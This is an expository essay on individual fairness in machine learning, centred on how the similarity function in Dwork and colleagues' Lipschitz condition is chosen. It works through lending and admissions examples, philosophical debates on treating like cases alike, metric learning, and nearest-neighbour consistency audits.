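# Individual fairness and the choice of a similarity function: who counts as similar, and can data decide?

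## What does it mean to treat similar users similarly?

Individual fairness requires a system that makes decisions about people to give similar treatment to those who are similar for the decision at hand. The system might be a lending model, an admissions procedure, or software that picks which advertisement a website visitor sees. The idea is far older than computing, but *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011, usually cited as 2012) gave it its standard technical form.

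Two people apply to the same bank for the same loan. They earn about the same, owe about the same, and have paid their bills equally reliably, but the bank accepts one and rejects the other. The rejected applicant can complain by pointing to the other applicant, without knowing how the bank treats women, or any other group, on average. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues treat this comparison between individuals as the defining feature of individual fairness. A decision about one person can be right or wrong on its own, but it raises a question of fairness only when compared with how someone else was treated.

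The bank can reply that the other applicant has held her job for nine years, while you have held yours for nine months. The principle of treating similar people similarly doesn't settle whether that difference should count, or how much, and some critics conclude that the principle is empty. To get a rule that a computer can check, someone has to put a number on how alike any two applicants are.

### The definition

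Dwork and colleagues assume that this number exists for every pair of people. Their condition is then one line:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y) \quad \text{for every pair of people } x \text{ and } y.$$

Here $M$ is the decision system, a randomised classifier. $M(x)$ is a set of probabilities, such as a 60% chance of acceptance and a 40% chance of rejection, from which the system draws an outcome at random. The similarity function $d$ gives the distance between two people, which is zero if they count as the same for this decision and larger the more they differ. $D$ is the distance between two treatments.

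The small $d$ is the distance between two applicants, and someone has to set it before the bank decides anything. The capital $D$ measures how differently the bank treats them, and choosing it is mostly a technical matter. The usual choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two people's chances of each outcome. de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives the example of one user with chances of 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69 for three outcomes and another with 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69. Their treatments are 0.01 apart. For a yes-or-no decision, this distance is the difference between the two people's chances of acceptance.

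Choosing $D$ also takes some judgment. Two applicants with 1% and 10% chances of getting a loan are only 0.09 apart in total variation, but the second is ten times as likely to get it. Dwork and colleagues offer a second measure, based on ratios instead of differences, that would put these two treatments very far apart.

The inequality is called the Lipschitz condition because mathematicians call a function "Lipschitz" if the distance between any two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs. Some papers write this multiple explicitly, but Dwork and colleagues include it in $d$, so whoever supplies the similarity function also chooses its scale. Doubling every distance doesn't change who is more similar to whom, but it allows twice as much difference in treatment.

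The condition needs the lottery because, without chance, the treatments of two applicants are either identical or as different as they can be, so any pair less than 1 apart must get the same answer. If applicants are lined up from weakest to strongest, each barely different from the next, a bank with a fixed cutoff has to switch from no to yes somewhere along the line, and there it treats two nearly identical people in opposite ways. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when the possible applicants form a continuum like this, the only non-random yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition give everyone the same answer. With randomness, two people at distance zero get equal odds but may still get different results.

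### What the lender can still do

Giving everyone the same treatment always satisfies the condition, because the left-hand side is then zero for every pair. A bank that lends to nobody is individually fair. Dwork and colleagues therefore bring in the decision maker's own interests, through a loss function $L(x, a)$ that states what it costs the bank to give outcome $a$ to person $x$. The bank picks the system with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition:

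$$\min_M \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(x)} \, L(x,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y) \text{ for all } x, y.$$

With total variation as $D$, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The program gets large, though, because each pair of applicants has its own constraint, and 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs.

Suppose the lender wants to accept applicant x and reject applicant y. Let $p$ be x's chance of acceptance and $q$ be y's. The lender can err by rejecting x, with probability $1 - p$, or by accepting y, with probability $q$. These probabilities add up to $1 - (p - q)$. The fairness condition caps $p - q$ at $d(x, y)$, so they sum to at least $1 - d(x, y)$.

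If $d = 0.2$, the probability of rejecting x plus the probability of accepting y is at least 0.8. The lender could accept x always and y 80% of the time, x 60% and y 40% of the time, or x 20% of the time and y never. The best choice depends on the loss function. If a bad loan costs five times as much as a missed good one, the last option is the cheapest, and the lender rejects x 80% of the time despite wanting x as a customer. If $d = 0.7$, the sum can fall to 0.3, for instance by accepting x always and y 30% of the time, and at $d = 1$ the constraint has no effect.

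These cases differ only in the similarity function $d$, not in the applicants or the lender's forecasts and costs. The choice of $d$ therefore largely determines which decisions count as fair. Ben-David and colleagues criticize the definition for this, saying that it "outsources" the question of what a fair decision is to the search for a suitable $d$.

They also object that the condition limits how differently the bank may treat two people, regardless of which of them it treats worse. If the bank accepts only one of a hundred applicants who all count as similar, the other ninety-nine have a grievance. Yet the bank can fix the violation by rejecting the one it accepted, which makes one person worse off and nobody better off.

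Dwork and colleagues separated $L$ from $d$ because they had little trust in the decision maker. Their running example came from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report on a tracking network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. In the proposed scheme, a trusted party that holds the data assigns the segments, subject to the condition. The company can express its commercial aims through the loss function $L$, and those aims can differ widely under the same $d$. One advertiser may seek people with poor credit, while another seeks people with good credit. Any decision the company then bases on the assigned segment alone still meets the condition.

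### Individuals and groups

The main rival to this approach is group fairness, which constrains averages across groups. Its simplest version, statistical parity, requires equal rates, so if 30% of men get the loan, 30% of women should too. Other versions compare error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants in each group whom the bank wrongly rejects.

Dwork and colleagues thought equal rates were often desirable but insufficient. In their best example, a firm does not want to employ members of some minority, but the law or public opinion obliges it to hire them at the same rate as everyone else. It meets that rate by deliberately picking unqualified members of the minority. The new hires do badly, and the firm can cite their track record when it discriminates later. A firm with no ill will can produce the same result by choosing carefully among the applicants it understands and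 at random among those it doesn't. De Raaij gives an example with two groups of four people, half of each group qualified. The classifier accepts half of each group, but gets every decision right in one and every decision wrong in the other.

Individual fairness rules this out if $d$ places a qualified member of one group close to a qualified member of the other. If $d$ put the two groups far apart, the same eight decisions would be allowed.

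Dwork and colleagues had two objections to deleting protected attributes, such as race or sex, from the data a system sees. First, months of browsing history can encode the deleted trait many times over. Second, the same evidence can mean different things in different groups. Suppose that in one community the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while everywhere else the reverse is true. An employer who looks for talent among finance graduates, without knowing which community they come from, will pick the wrong people from that community. The "awareness" in the paper's title is the knowledge of who is really similar to whom, and getting that right may require looking at group membership.

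A more recent reason to look beyond group averages comes from medicine. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that systems for reading chest X-rays severely underdiagnose patients from under-served groups. Raising the estimated chance of pneumonia for every such patient might narrow the gap between group averages, but it would make no sense as a diagnosis for any individual patient.

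Individual and group fairness also differ in what it takes to prove a violation. Two people and their treatments are enough to show that a system violates the Lipschitz condition, whatever it does to everyone else. Ben-David and colleagues observe that no fixed number of cases can prove a violation of equal rates, because adding or removing people can make the rates equal or unequal. A group criterion is therefore little help to someone who believes a system has wronged her.

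### When similar treatment gives equal rates

The Lipschitz condition sometimes produces equal group rates even though it doesn't require them. Dwork and colleagues used the Earthmover distance to work out exactly when this happens. If each group is a heap of earth spread over the space of possible applicants, the Earthmover distance is the smallest average distance the earth must move to reshape one heap into the other. When $D$ is total variation, and $d$ obeys the usual rules for distances and never exceeds 1, the Earthmover distance between the groups equals the largest gap in acceptance rates that any system meeting the condition can produce. For example, if the groups are the same size and every member of one has a counterpart in the other at distance 0.05, the rates can differ by at most five percentage points.

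The guarantee is weak when the groups are far apart. In another of the paper's examples, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and $d$, based on something like credit scores, splits everyone into a low tier and a high tier. People within a tier are nearly identical, but the tiers are very distant from each other. In a town of 1,000, the low tier would contain 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the other 900 people. The condition permits a lender to show its good offer only to the high tier, so 10% of the minority would see it, compared with 90% of everyone else.

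That may be right if the tiers track the ability to repay. But Dwork and colleagues noticed that a hostile lender could exploit it by replacing the low-tier offer with an insulting one, which would drive away nine tenths of the minority and only a tenth of its other customers. Adding a requirement of equal rates does not help much. The minority's low-tier members would need high-tier treatment, similar low-tier members of the majority would then need it too, and the lender would be pushed towards treating everyone alike.

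Their solution, called fair affirmative action, requires equal rates across groups and the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes the condition between groups. It matches each minority member to majority members as closely as equal rates allow, and gives her the treatment they receive. An alternative is to change $d$ so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest of the other, on the view that a low score partly reflects unequal access to resources. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) takes the first approach, allowing decision rules to depend on the sensitive attribute so that both kinds of fairness can hold.

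### Where the distance comes from

The 2011 paper proposed that $d$ should express the truth about who is similar where that truth is available, and otherwise the best approximation that society can agree on. Citing the philosopher John Rawls, the paper says $d$ should be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. It should typically come from outside the company, either imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. The paper also suggests other arrangements, including letting users choose which of their attributes count.

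Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that the similarity metric was among the hardest parts of their framework to justify, and they call it "hypothetical" in the abstract. They argued that institutions already use such measures, mostly without publishing them. Lenders have credit scores. Colleges combine grades with test results, and some add points for applicants from disadvantaged groups. One decision-support project in cardiology looked for past patients similar to the current patient. These are only partial precedents, because a credit score, as Dwork and colleagues concede, is more naturally seen as a measure of quality than of similarity, and the cardiology system did not yet supply the distance that the definition needs.

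For building a new $d$, the paper suggested machine learning for comparisons within a group and human insight for comparisons across groups. It also considered a panel of experts who know the right distances but charge for each answer, and asked how few answers would be enough to reconstruct the remaining distances. The mathematics works with any $d$, right or wrong, which is convenient for the theory but doesn't protect applicants from a wrong $d$. Fifteen years later, Olson and colleagues report that the lack of a usable similarity function has prevented widespread adoption of individual fairness, even in fields such as personalised medicine where it is clearly needed.

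### Turning people into points

Most attempts to supply $d$ start from a list of numbers for each person. For example, the numbers might be monthly income and monthly debt payments, in thousands of dollars. Ann earns 4 and pays 1, Ben earns 6 and pays 3, and Cal earns 4 and pays 3. By Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points on a plot, Ann is closer to Cal than to Ben. A loan officer might well consider Ann more similar to Ben, since they each have 3 left after debt payments and Cal has 1.

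The Mahalanobis distance, which takes its name from the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, lets the designer correct the ruler. It weights the features, and their combinations, by a table of numbers $M$ (a matrix, unrelated to the classifier $M$ above):

$$d_M(x, y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top M\, (x-y)}.$$

For two features, the expression under the root is $a\,u^2 + 2b\,uv + c\,v^2$, where $u$ is the difference in income, $v$ is the difference in debt payments, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the entries of the matrix. Setting $a = c = 1$ and $b = 0$ gives ordinary straight-line distance. Lowering $c$ makes debt matter less, and setting $b = c = 0$ removes it from the comparison. Setting $a = c = 1$ and $b = -1$ gives $(u - v)^2$, so only the difference in income left after debt payments counts.

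| Pair | Ruler distance | Mahalanobis distance with b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 2.8 | 0 |
| Ann and Cal | 2 | 2 |
| Ben and Cal | 2 | 2 |

*A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (Bellet, Habrard and Sebban, 2013) shows that a Mahalanobis distance is always the ordinary straight-line distance after a linear re-mapping of the features. In the calculation above, the re-mapping replaces each person's two numbers with one, income minus debt payments, which is the same for Ann and Ben.

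A re-mapping of this sort is a simple embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a person, word or text so that similar things lie close together. Olson and colleagues describe learning a Mahalanobis distance as learning an embedding in which straight-line distance is the similarity function. Neural networks can produce embeddings with hundreds of numbers, few of which have a meaning as readable as "money left over", but the distance between points can still serve as the similarity function.

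The matrix has three entries to set for two features and 5,050 for a hundred. This is one reason for metric learning, which Bellet and colleagues survey. In metric learning, an algorithm sets the entries using examples of things that should be close or far apart.

Any choice of entries is a judgment about who counts as similar. With $b = -1$, Ann and Ben count as identical, so the bank must give them the same odds, although Ben pays half of his income to creditors and Ann pays a quarter of hers. The scale matters just as much. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a distance of 2 between Ann and Cal leaves the bank free to accept her and reject him every time. Dividing all the distances by ten reduces theirs to 0.2, and then the bank's probability of rejecting Ann plus its probability of accepting Cal must be at least 0.8.

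## Is there a fact about who is similar?

A loan officer who sets the entries of that matrix can get them wrong only if there is a right answer about how alike Ann and Ben are. Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about whether there is one long before anyone wanted to measure similarity, because a judge who must treat like cases alike has to decide which cases are alike, just as a bank does.

People usually trace the maxim to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes a just distribution as a proportion between people and shares:

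$$\frac{\text{merit of } P}{\text{merit of } Q} = \frac{\text{share of } P}{\text{share of } Q}$$

If P merits twice as much as Q, P should get twice as much. This rule is stricter than the Lipschitz condition because it also forbids equal shares for people of unequal merit. A lottery that gave every loan applicant the same odds would violate the rule.

Aristotle knew that the formula leaves out what people fight about. Everyone agrees that shares should follow merit, he writes, but democrats take merit to be free birth, oligarchs wealth, and aristocrats excellence. In the *Politics* he says the best flutes should go to the best flute players, whatever their family or looks. Flutes are an easy case because a flute, unlike a university place, has one obvious use.

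In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the maxim "treat like cases alike" incomplete. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so the maxim is an empty form until someone decides which resemblances matter. In court, the law often settles this. A judge applying a statute against murder considers whether the accused killed someone intentionally and ignores the colour of his hair. But a statute can't settle whether it is fair, and a designer who has to write a similarity function from scratch is closer to the legislator's position than to the judge's.

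### Westen's argument that equality is empty

Westen, an American law professor, went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that lawyers and moralists should stop appealing to equality altogether. Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the argument before attacking it, and it runs roughly like this:

1. "People who are alike" can't mean people who are alike in every respect. No two people are, so the rule would never apply.
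2. It can't mean people who are alike in some respect either. Any two people are, so everyone would have to get the same treatment.
3. It must therefore mean people who are alike in a respect that matters morally.
4. Nobody can read moral likeness off the world. It follows from a standard that says which people should get which treatment.
5. Anyone who has such a standard can apply it to one person at a time, and comparing people then adds nothing.

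Suppose the bank's standard is that anyone with at least $3,000 a month left after debt payments should get the loan. Ann and Ben each have $3,000 left, so both should get it. But Ann's claim rests on her own finances and would be just as good if Ben had never applied.

Chemerinsky replied in *In Defense of Equality* (1983) that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. He held that equality is still the only idea from which we learn that treating people differently matters. Westen answered in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983) that equality's emptiness is part of what the word means.

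Burton replied that rules have the same problem. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but its text doesn't specify whether this covers hanging a state governor in effigy. A court has to ask whether hanging an effigy is more like making a speech against the governor or more like hanging a person. So the standard in step 4 may depend on judgments of likeness. If Westen's test disqualifies equality, it also disqualifies rules, which would leave lawyers with nothing to argue from. This is a good objection to Westen's step 5. It shows that standards and comparisons depend on each other, but it doesn't give likeness any content of its own.

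Kent Greenawalt, a law professor at Columbia, imagined identical twins with identical backgrounds who are equally to blame for a burglary. The first twin has already got probation. The judge who sentences the second believes that prison is the right punishment for both. Greenawalt thinks this judge now has a reason to choose probation, even while believing it to be the wrong sentence. That reason must come from the comparison with the first twin, because the judge's standard of punishment supports prison.

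Other reasons might outweigh it, and the example works only because the twins are indisputably alike. Whether two real applicants are alike is usually open to dispute.

In *The Substance of Equality*, a review of Westen's later book on the subject, Waldron (1991) asks how anyone is supposed to choose the standard. During the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, Israel issued gas masks to its citizens but not to the residents of the occupied territories, saying that there weren't enough. The government put citizens first, but it could have put rescue workers first, or the people most exposed to an attack. An official could apply any of these rules consistently, so "treat like cases alike" doesn't help choose between them.

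Waldron thinks a deeper principle does help, which is that a government owes equal concern to everyone it governs. Giving masks to citizens first offers nothing to non-citizens, while giving them to rescue workers first helps everyone a little, since anyone might need rescuing. Giving them to the most exposed people first would bring those people's risk closer to everyone else's. If people with a sealed room face a 10% chance of harm in an attack and people without one face a 50% chance, masks would bring the second group's risk down to about 10%. Equal concern therefore counts against the citizens-first rule, but it doesn't determine which of the other two is better.

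Westen could fairly answer that equal concern is just another moral standard, and that the maxim by itself is still empty. But for similarity functions, Waldron's result is more useful than deciding whether the maxim is empty, because it implies that some ways of deciding who is similar may be indefensible even if no single way is correct.

### Alike in what respect?

Hart and Westen both take it for granted that any two people are alike in some ways. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay from the early 1970s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that counting shared properties can't show which things are more alike, because every pair shares the same number. He treats a property as a class of things, so that being red is the class of all red things. A class that contains both Ann and Ben can include or leave out each other thing in the world, so in a world of $n$ things there are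 $2^{n-2}$ such classes, and the same is true for any other pair. Among ten applicants, any two share exactly 256 of the 1,023 possible properties, however well or badly matched they are.

Most of these properties are trivial, such as being either Ann, Ben or the ninth applicant. Goodman considers counting only the important ones, but importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and each owner about where the bag is going. They will group the same bags differently, and none of them is wrong.

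One can resist the arithmetic by arguing that some properties are more genuine than others. Blue does seem more like purple than like yellow, even if we can invent classes that group it with yellow. But this distinction won't help the bank much, because an applicant's income, height and blood group are all genuine properties, and only income has anything to do with repaying a loan.

Goodman compares similarity to motion. To say that something moves is incomplete until we say relative to what, and to say that two bags are similar is incomplete until we say in what respect. But once we specify the respect, the notion of similarity tends to become unnecessary, which doesn't happen with motion. To say that two bags are similar in that both weigh 20 kilos is only to say that both weigh 20 kilos. This is very close to Westen's step 5. A similarity function does a little more than name a shared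 trait, because it also has to set how much income makes up for how much debt. Goodman argues that such weightings change too, and can change quickly.

His example of three discs shows that we can't always work backwards from a list of similar pairs to a single trait that makes them similar. One disc is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and the last half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. In the same way, any two of three applicants can share a qualification without all three having one in common.

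Once we choose the respect in which to compare people, we still have to decide how finely to measure it. Waldron describes two objects that weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a scientific balance, while a grocer's scale shows a pound for each. Which scale to use depends on the purpose. He thinks the same is true of voting. IQ tests would reveal large differences in reasoning ability among adults, but supporters of one vote per adult don't dispute the results. They think voting rights call for a crude measure of whether someone can reason at all. In the Lipschitz condition, the scale of $d$ reflects this choice.

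So for Goodman there can be a fact about similarity once someone has fixed a purpose. If the purpose is to balance an aircraft, two 20-kilo bags are the same, and anyone who says otherwise is wrong. But when we compare people, we often disagree about the purpose. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people an "essentially contested" construct, meaning roughly that people hold rival understandings of it and no measurement can settle which is right. It predicts that any practical measure will probably fail to capture what similarity involves, and it criticises Dwork and colleagues for playing this down when they suggested a metric "agreed upon by society". The claim that similarity is essentially contested seems right for university admissions but too strong for some narrower tasks. Few people would dispute what makes two patients alike when setting a drug dose by body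 weight.

### One set of records, two similarity functions

People who agree on the purpose can still disagree about what the records show. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), distinguish the traits that ought to drive a decision (the construct space) from the data that the decision maker has (the observed space). For example, a university may care about academic ability, but it sees test scores. Fairness concerns distances in the construct space, which nobody can observe, so a designer needs some assumption about how the scores relate to ability.

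"On the (im)possibility of fairness" describes two assumptions about how data relate to people's underlying traits. "What you see is what you get" holds that the data reflect those traits with little distortion. "We're all equal" holds that the groups are alike underneath, so a gap between their recorded scores comes from how society produced the scores, for instance through unequal schooling or access to test preparation.

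Suppose four applicants have taken the SAT, an American admissions test. Ada (1400) and Alec (1250) belong to one group. Bea (1250) and Bob (1100) belong to another, whose average is 150 points lower. The distance between two people is the difference in their scores divided by 300. If the university believes the groups are alike in what the test is meant to measure, it adds 150 points to Bea's and Bob's scores before calculating distances.

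| Pair | Distance if the scores can be trusted | Distance if the groups are alike underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Bea | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alec and Bea | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ada and Bob | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alec and Bob | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ada and Alec | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bea and Bob | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The four records can't settle whether Bea should have the same chance of admission as Alec or as Ada. The university must treat her like Alec if it trusts the scores, but like Ada if it believes that the groups are alike underneath.

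Both columns are simplifications. Treating Ada and Bea as equals assumes both that the groups are alike underneath and that the test ranks people correctly within each group. The truth may also lie between the two columns. If only half of the gap is distortion, Bea is 0.25 from both Ada and Alec.

Waiting a few years to see the students' grades may not settle who was similar. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2021) describes a university that trains a system to pick students who will succeed, and the system learns to prefer white applicants. Its predictions turn out to be highly accurate, because racism at the university holds black students back. The grades are one more set of observations, so someone still has to decide whether to trust them.

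Friedler and colleagues linked trust in the data with individual fairness and belief in underlying equality with group fairness. Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that the two kinds of fairness can rest on the same moral assumptions, as the four applicants illustrate. Suppose the university gives Ada and Bea a 75% chance each, and Alec and Bob 25% each. Both groups have an average chance of 50%. The decisions also satisfy the Lipschitz condition under the right-hand column, so someone who blames the gap on unequal schooling can endorse them as fair to both individuals and groups. Under the left-hand column the same decisions are individually unfair, because Alec and Bea count as identical but their chances differ by 50 percentage points.

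Binns argues that the disagreement is mainly about what caused the gap and what justice requires in response, and that the choice between individual and group measures is secondary. He writes that the demand for consistency, by itself, "tells us very little and leaves everything to be debated".

### Fleisher's four objections

Fleisher accepts that individual fairness methods are useful, but he argues against the claim that individual fairness defines fairness or should take priority over other tests.

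He starts with cases in which a system treats everyone alike but badly. A university that rejects every applicant satisfies the condition. In a subtler case, designers build an individually fair system for scoring people's risk of reoffending, then raise every score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between people's scores don't change, so the system still satisfies the condition.

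One reply is that a university that wants students won't choose to reject them all, but this doesn't help with a jailer, who may not mind inflated risk scores. A more convincing reply is that these complaints are about non-comparative justice, while individual fairness covers only comparative justice. Waldron discusses this distinction, which comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Comparative justice depends on what other people get, and non-comparative justice doesn't. Waldron also repeats William Frankena's example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself, which is unjust even though everyone is treated equally. This reply concedes that similar treatment isn't sufficient for fairness, and Fleisher knows of no reply that claims it is.

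Treating similar people similarly may not always be necessary for fairness either. Fleisher cites work by Johnson and Jordan, who found that a distance-based version of "like cases alike" forbids sharp age limits, such as the minimum age for driving. A lottery for permission to drive, with odds that rose gradually around a teenager's sixteenth birthday, would satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but probably no one would want it.

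The next objection is that a similarity function learned from human judgments will contain any bias those people share. Averaging over many people removes their random errors but not a shared bias. If each of 10,000 people overstates the distance between black and white applicants by 0.1, give or take some random error, the average will still be about 0.1 too high. People may also be unaware of the bias, so asking them to be careful isn't enough.

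Fleisher gives much of the reply himself. All moral reasoning starts from human judgments, and philosophers handle the problem by checking intuitions against general principles and revising whichever seems less plausible. Group measures, such as equal acceptance rates, offer another check because they can reveal a bias that no single comparison would show. The objection is therefore a reason to audit learned functions, and it would apply equally to a function that one biased expert wrote by hand.

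Fleisher's third objection applies Hart's point to software. He compares the university admissions system that learned to prefer white applicants with one that adds points to black applicants' SAT scores to offset bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both systems take race into account, and someone can write a similarity function for each under which it satisfies individual fairness. The two cases are morally very different, whatever one thinks of affirmative action, and only a moral judgment can tell them apart. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) adds a formal result: when a system predicts scores, individual fairness itself can be manipulated, and some choices of features and metric make the condition very weak.

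The best reply is to stop claiming that individual fairness defines fairness, but still use it as a method. A similarity function can combine many separate moral judgments, and checking decisions against the Lipschitz condition can then reveal those that conflict with the judgments. Fleisher calls this promising, provided that the judgments fit together into a coherent function.

He doubts that they always do. An admissions committee is choosing between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and SAT scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide. Then Claire retakes the test and gets 1320, and the committee still can't decide, which seems reasonable. But if the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points would have decided it in Claire's favor. Philosophers call values like these incommensurable, because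 there is no common scale for trading one against the other.

Fleisher infers that no distance metric can represent this case. The committee is torn between Bridget and Claire, so he puts the distance between them near 0. The committee is also torn between Bridget and the improved Claire, so that distance is near 0 too. But the committee clearly prefers the improved Claire to the original, so the distance between those two must be larger, say 0.02. This breaks the triangle inequality, which requires the distance between the two Claires to be no greater than the sum of their distances from Bridget, and that sum is near 0.

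This argument treats Bridget and Claire as similar because neither is better, but that doesn't follow. They are quite different applicants, which is partly why the committee can't choose between them. If Bridget is 0.3 from both versions of Claire, and the two Claires are 0.02 apart, the contradiction disappears. Fleisher's conference poster derives the contradiction from each candidate's distance to an ideal student instead, but it also assumes that candidates between whom the committee can't choose must be equally far from the ideal.

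His deeper worry remains, because nothing in the committee's values sets the distance at 0.3 rather than 0.1 or 0.5. One response is to collect all the functions the committee could defend and, for each pair, use the largest distance that any of them gives. The resulting function still satisfies the triangle inequality, and any pair that violates the condition under it would violate the condition under all of those functions. But it protects applicants less, because the largest distance allows the most unequal treatment. Fleisher's own suggestion, a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom, has the same drawback.

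### Is the definition circular?

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that individual fairness is circular as a definition of fairness, because defining a distance requires prior moral judgments about what is fair. The problem seems worse in admissions, where judging who is similarly qualified requires already knowing who is qualified, and a university that knows this can admit those applicants directly.

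Many similarity functions are derived from an earlier judgment of merit. Suppose a university scores three applicants' merit at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and uses the differences between scores as distances. The first and second applicants are then 0.4 apart, the second and third 0.3, and the first and third 0.7. The university had already ranked the applicants by merit before it calculated these distances.

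But the reasoning doesn't run in reverse. Merit scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 produce exactly the same three distances and put the applicants in the opposite order. Someone who knows only the distances can't tell which applicant is the strongest, and very different admissions policies fit them:

| Policy | First applicant's chance | Second applicant's chance | Third applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
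| Follow the university's merit scores | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Favour the weakest | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Treat everyone the same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Admit hardly anyone | 30% | 10% | 0% |

All four satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so we can know how alike people are without knowing what each of them should get. A teacher can be sure that two essays deserve the same mark but unsure whether it should be a B or a C. Greenawalt's judge can be sure that the twins are equally guilty and still recognize that the right sentence is debatable.

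This blocks step 5 of Westen's argument, which needs a standard that assigns each person a treatment. A similarity function doesn't do that, so the comparison between people still affects how they may be treated. If the distances allowed only one policy, the condition would be redundant, as Westen said of equality. But they allow many, and the drawback, shown in the second row of the table, is that a system can satisfy the condition and still favour the weakest applicant.

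How much a designer must know in advance also varies from pair to pair. Fleisher describes two applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom comes from a less wealthy family. A system scores the wealthier applicant at 0.9 and the other at 0.7. Someone can object to this by judging only that family wealth shouldn't count, without any view about how good either applicant is. But to place Bridget exactly 0.3 from Claire, a designer must judge how much charity work is worth relative to science prizes, and a function that covers every pair of applicants needs thousands of judgments like that.

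## What goes wrong when similarity is fixed by hand?

An institution that wants a similarity function usually writes a short formula to calculate all the distances, rather than judging thousands of pairs one at a time. The simplest method is to give each person a single score and take the difference between two people's scores. A lender can treat applicants with credit scores of 700 and 690 as 10 points apart, and a college can do the same with an admissions index that combines grades and test results.

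Suppose a college's index is 200 times the grade average (out of 4) plus the SAT score. Dan has a grade average of 3.9 and an SAT score of 1200. Eve has 3.4 and 1300. Both have an index of 1980, so they count as identical and must get the same chance of admission. If the college multiplies grades by 300 instead, Dan is 50 points ahead. Adding points for disadvantaged applicants also changes who counts as identical.

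Many decisions have no accepted score. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, observes that similarity functions designed for a specific application are rarely available, so auditors commonly use the recorded features to find each person's nearest neighbours. They usually measure nearness by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance that put Ann closer to Cal than to Ben.

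### The consistency score

The usual summary of such an audit is the consistency score, which compares each person's outcome with the average outcome of her nearest neighbours. The documentation of AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, defines it as

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\hat y_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \hat y_j\,\right|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $\hat y_i$ is the outcome for person $i$ (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), and $N_k(i)$ is the set of $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours. If the bank accepts Ann and four of her five neighbours, the difference between her outcome and her neighbours' average is $|1 - 0.8| = 0.2$. The score is 1 minus the average of these differences, so the best possible score is 1. *Understanding Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning Models* (2024) uses such a score to assess classifiers trained on a university's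 shortlisting, recommendation and offer decisions.

Someone has to choose $k$, and the principle of treating similar people similarly doesn't determine it. AIF360 uses five neighbours by default, and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) also uses five. *iFair* (2018) uses ten, and *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses a hundred, partly to limit the computation.

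The nearest neighbours may also be far away. A surgeon who applies for a loan at a bank whose other customers are all students still gets five neighbours. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) instead compares each person only with people within a cut-off distance. If the cut-off is too wide, it includes people who aren't comparable. If it is too narrow, some people have no neighbours, so their measured inconsistency is automatically zero, the same score they would get if they were treated perfectly consistently. Zhao and Ng therefore report separately how many people have at least one neighbour.

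Averaging can hide unequal treatment too. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of a loan and her five neighbours have chances of 0%, 0%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The neighbours' average is 50%, so the difference between her chance and the average is zero, even though four of the five are treated very differently from her. *iFair* avoids this by averaging the differences between her and each neighbour, which gives 0.4. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two versions always agree.

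### Units and weights

A lender records each applicant's income and number of late payments in the past year. Applicant A earns $40,000 and has no late payments, B earns $42,000 and has three, and C earns $55,000 and has none. The Euclidean distances between them depend on the unit used for income.

| Pair | Income in thousands | Income in tens of thousands |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.6 | 3.0 |
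| A and C | 15 | 1.5 |
| B and C | 13.3 | 3.3 |

With income in thousands, A's nearest neighbour is B, the applicant with three late payments. With income in tens of thousands, it is C. If the lender accepts A and C and rejects B, the consistency score with one neighbour each is 0 when income is in thousands, because every applicant's nearest neighbour got the opposite decision. For the same applicants and decisions, the score is 0.67 when income is in tens of thousands.

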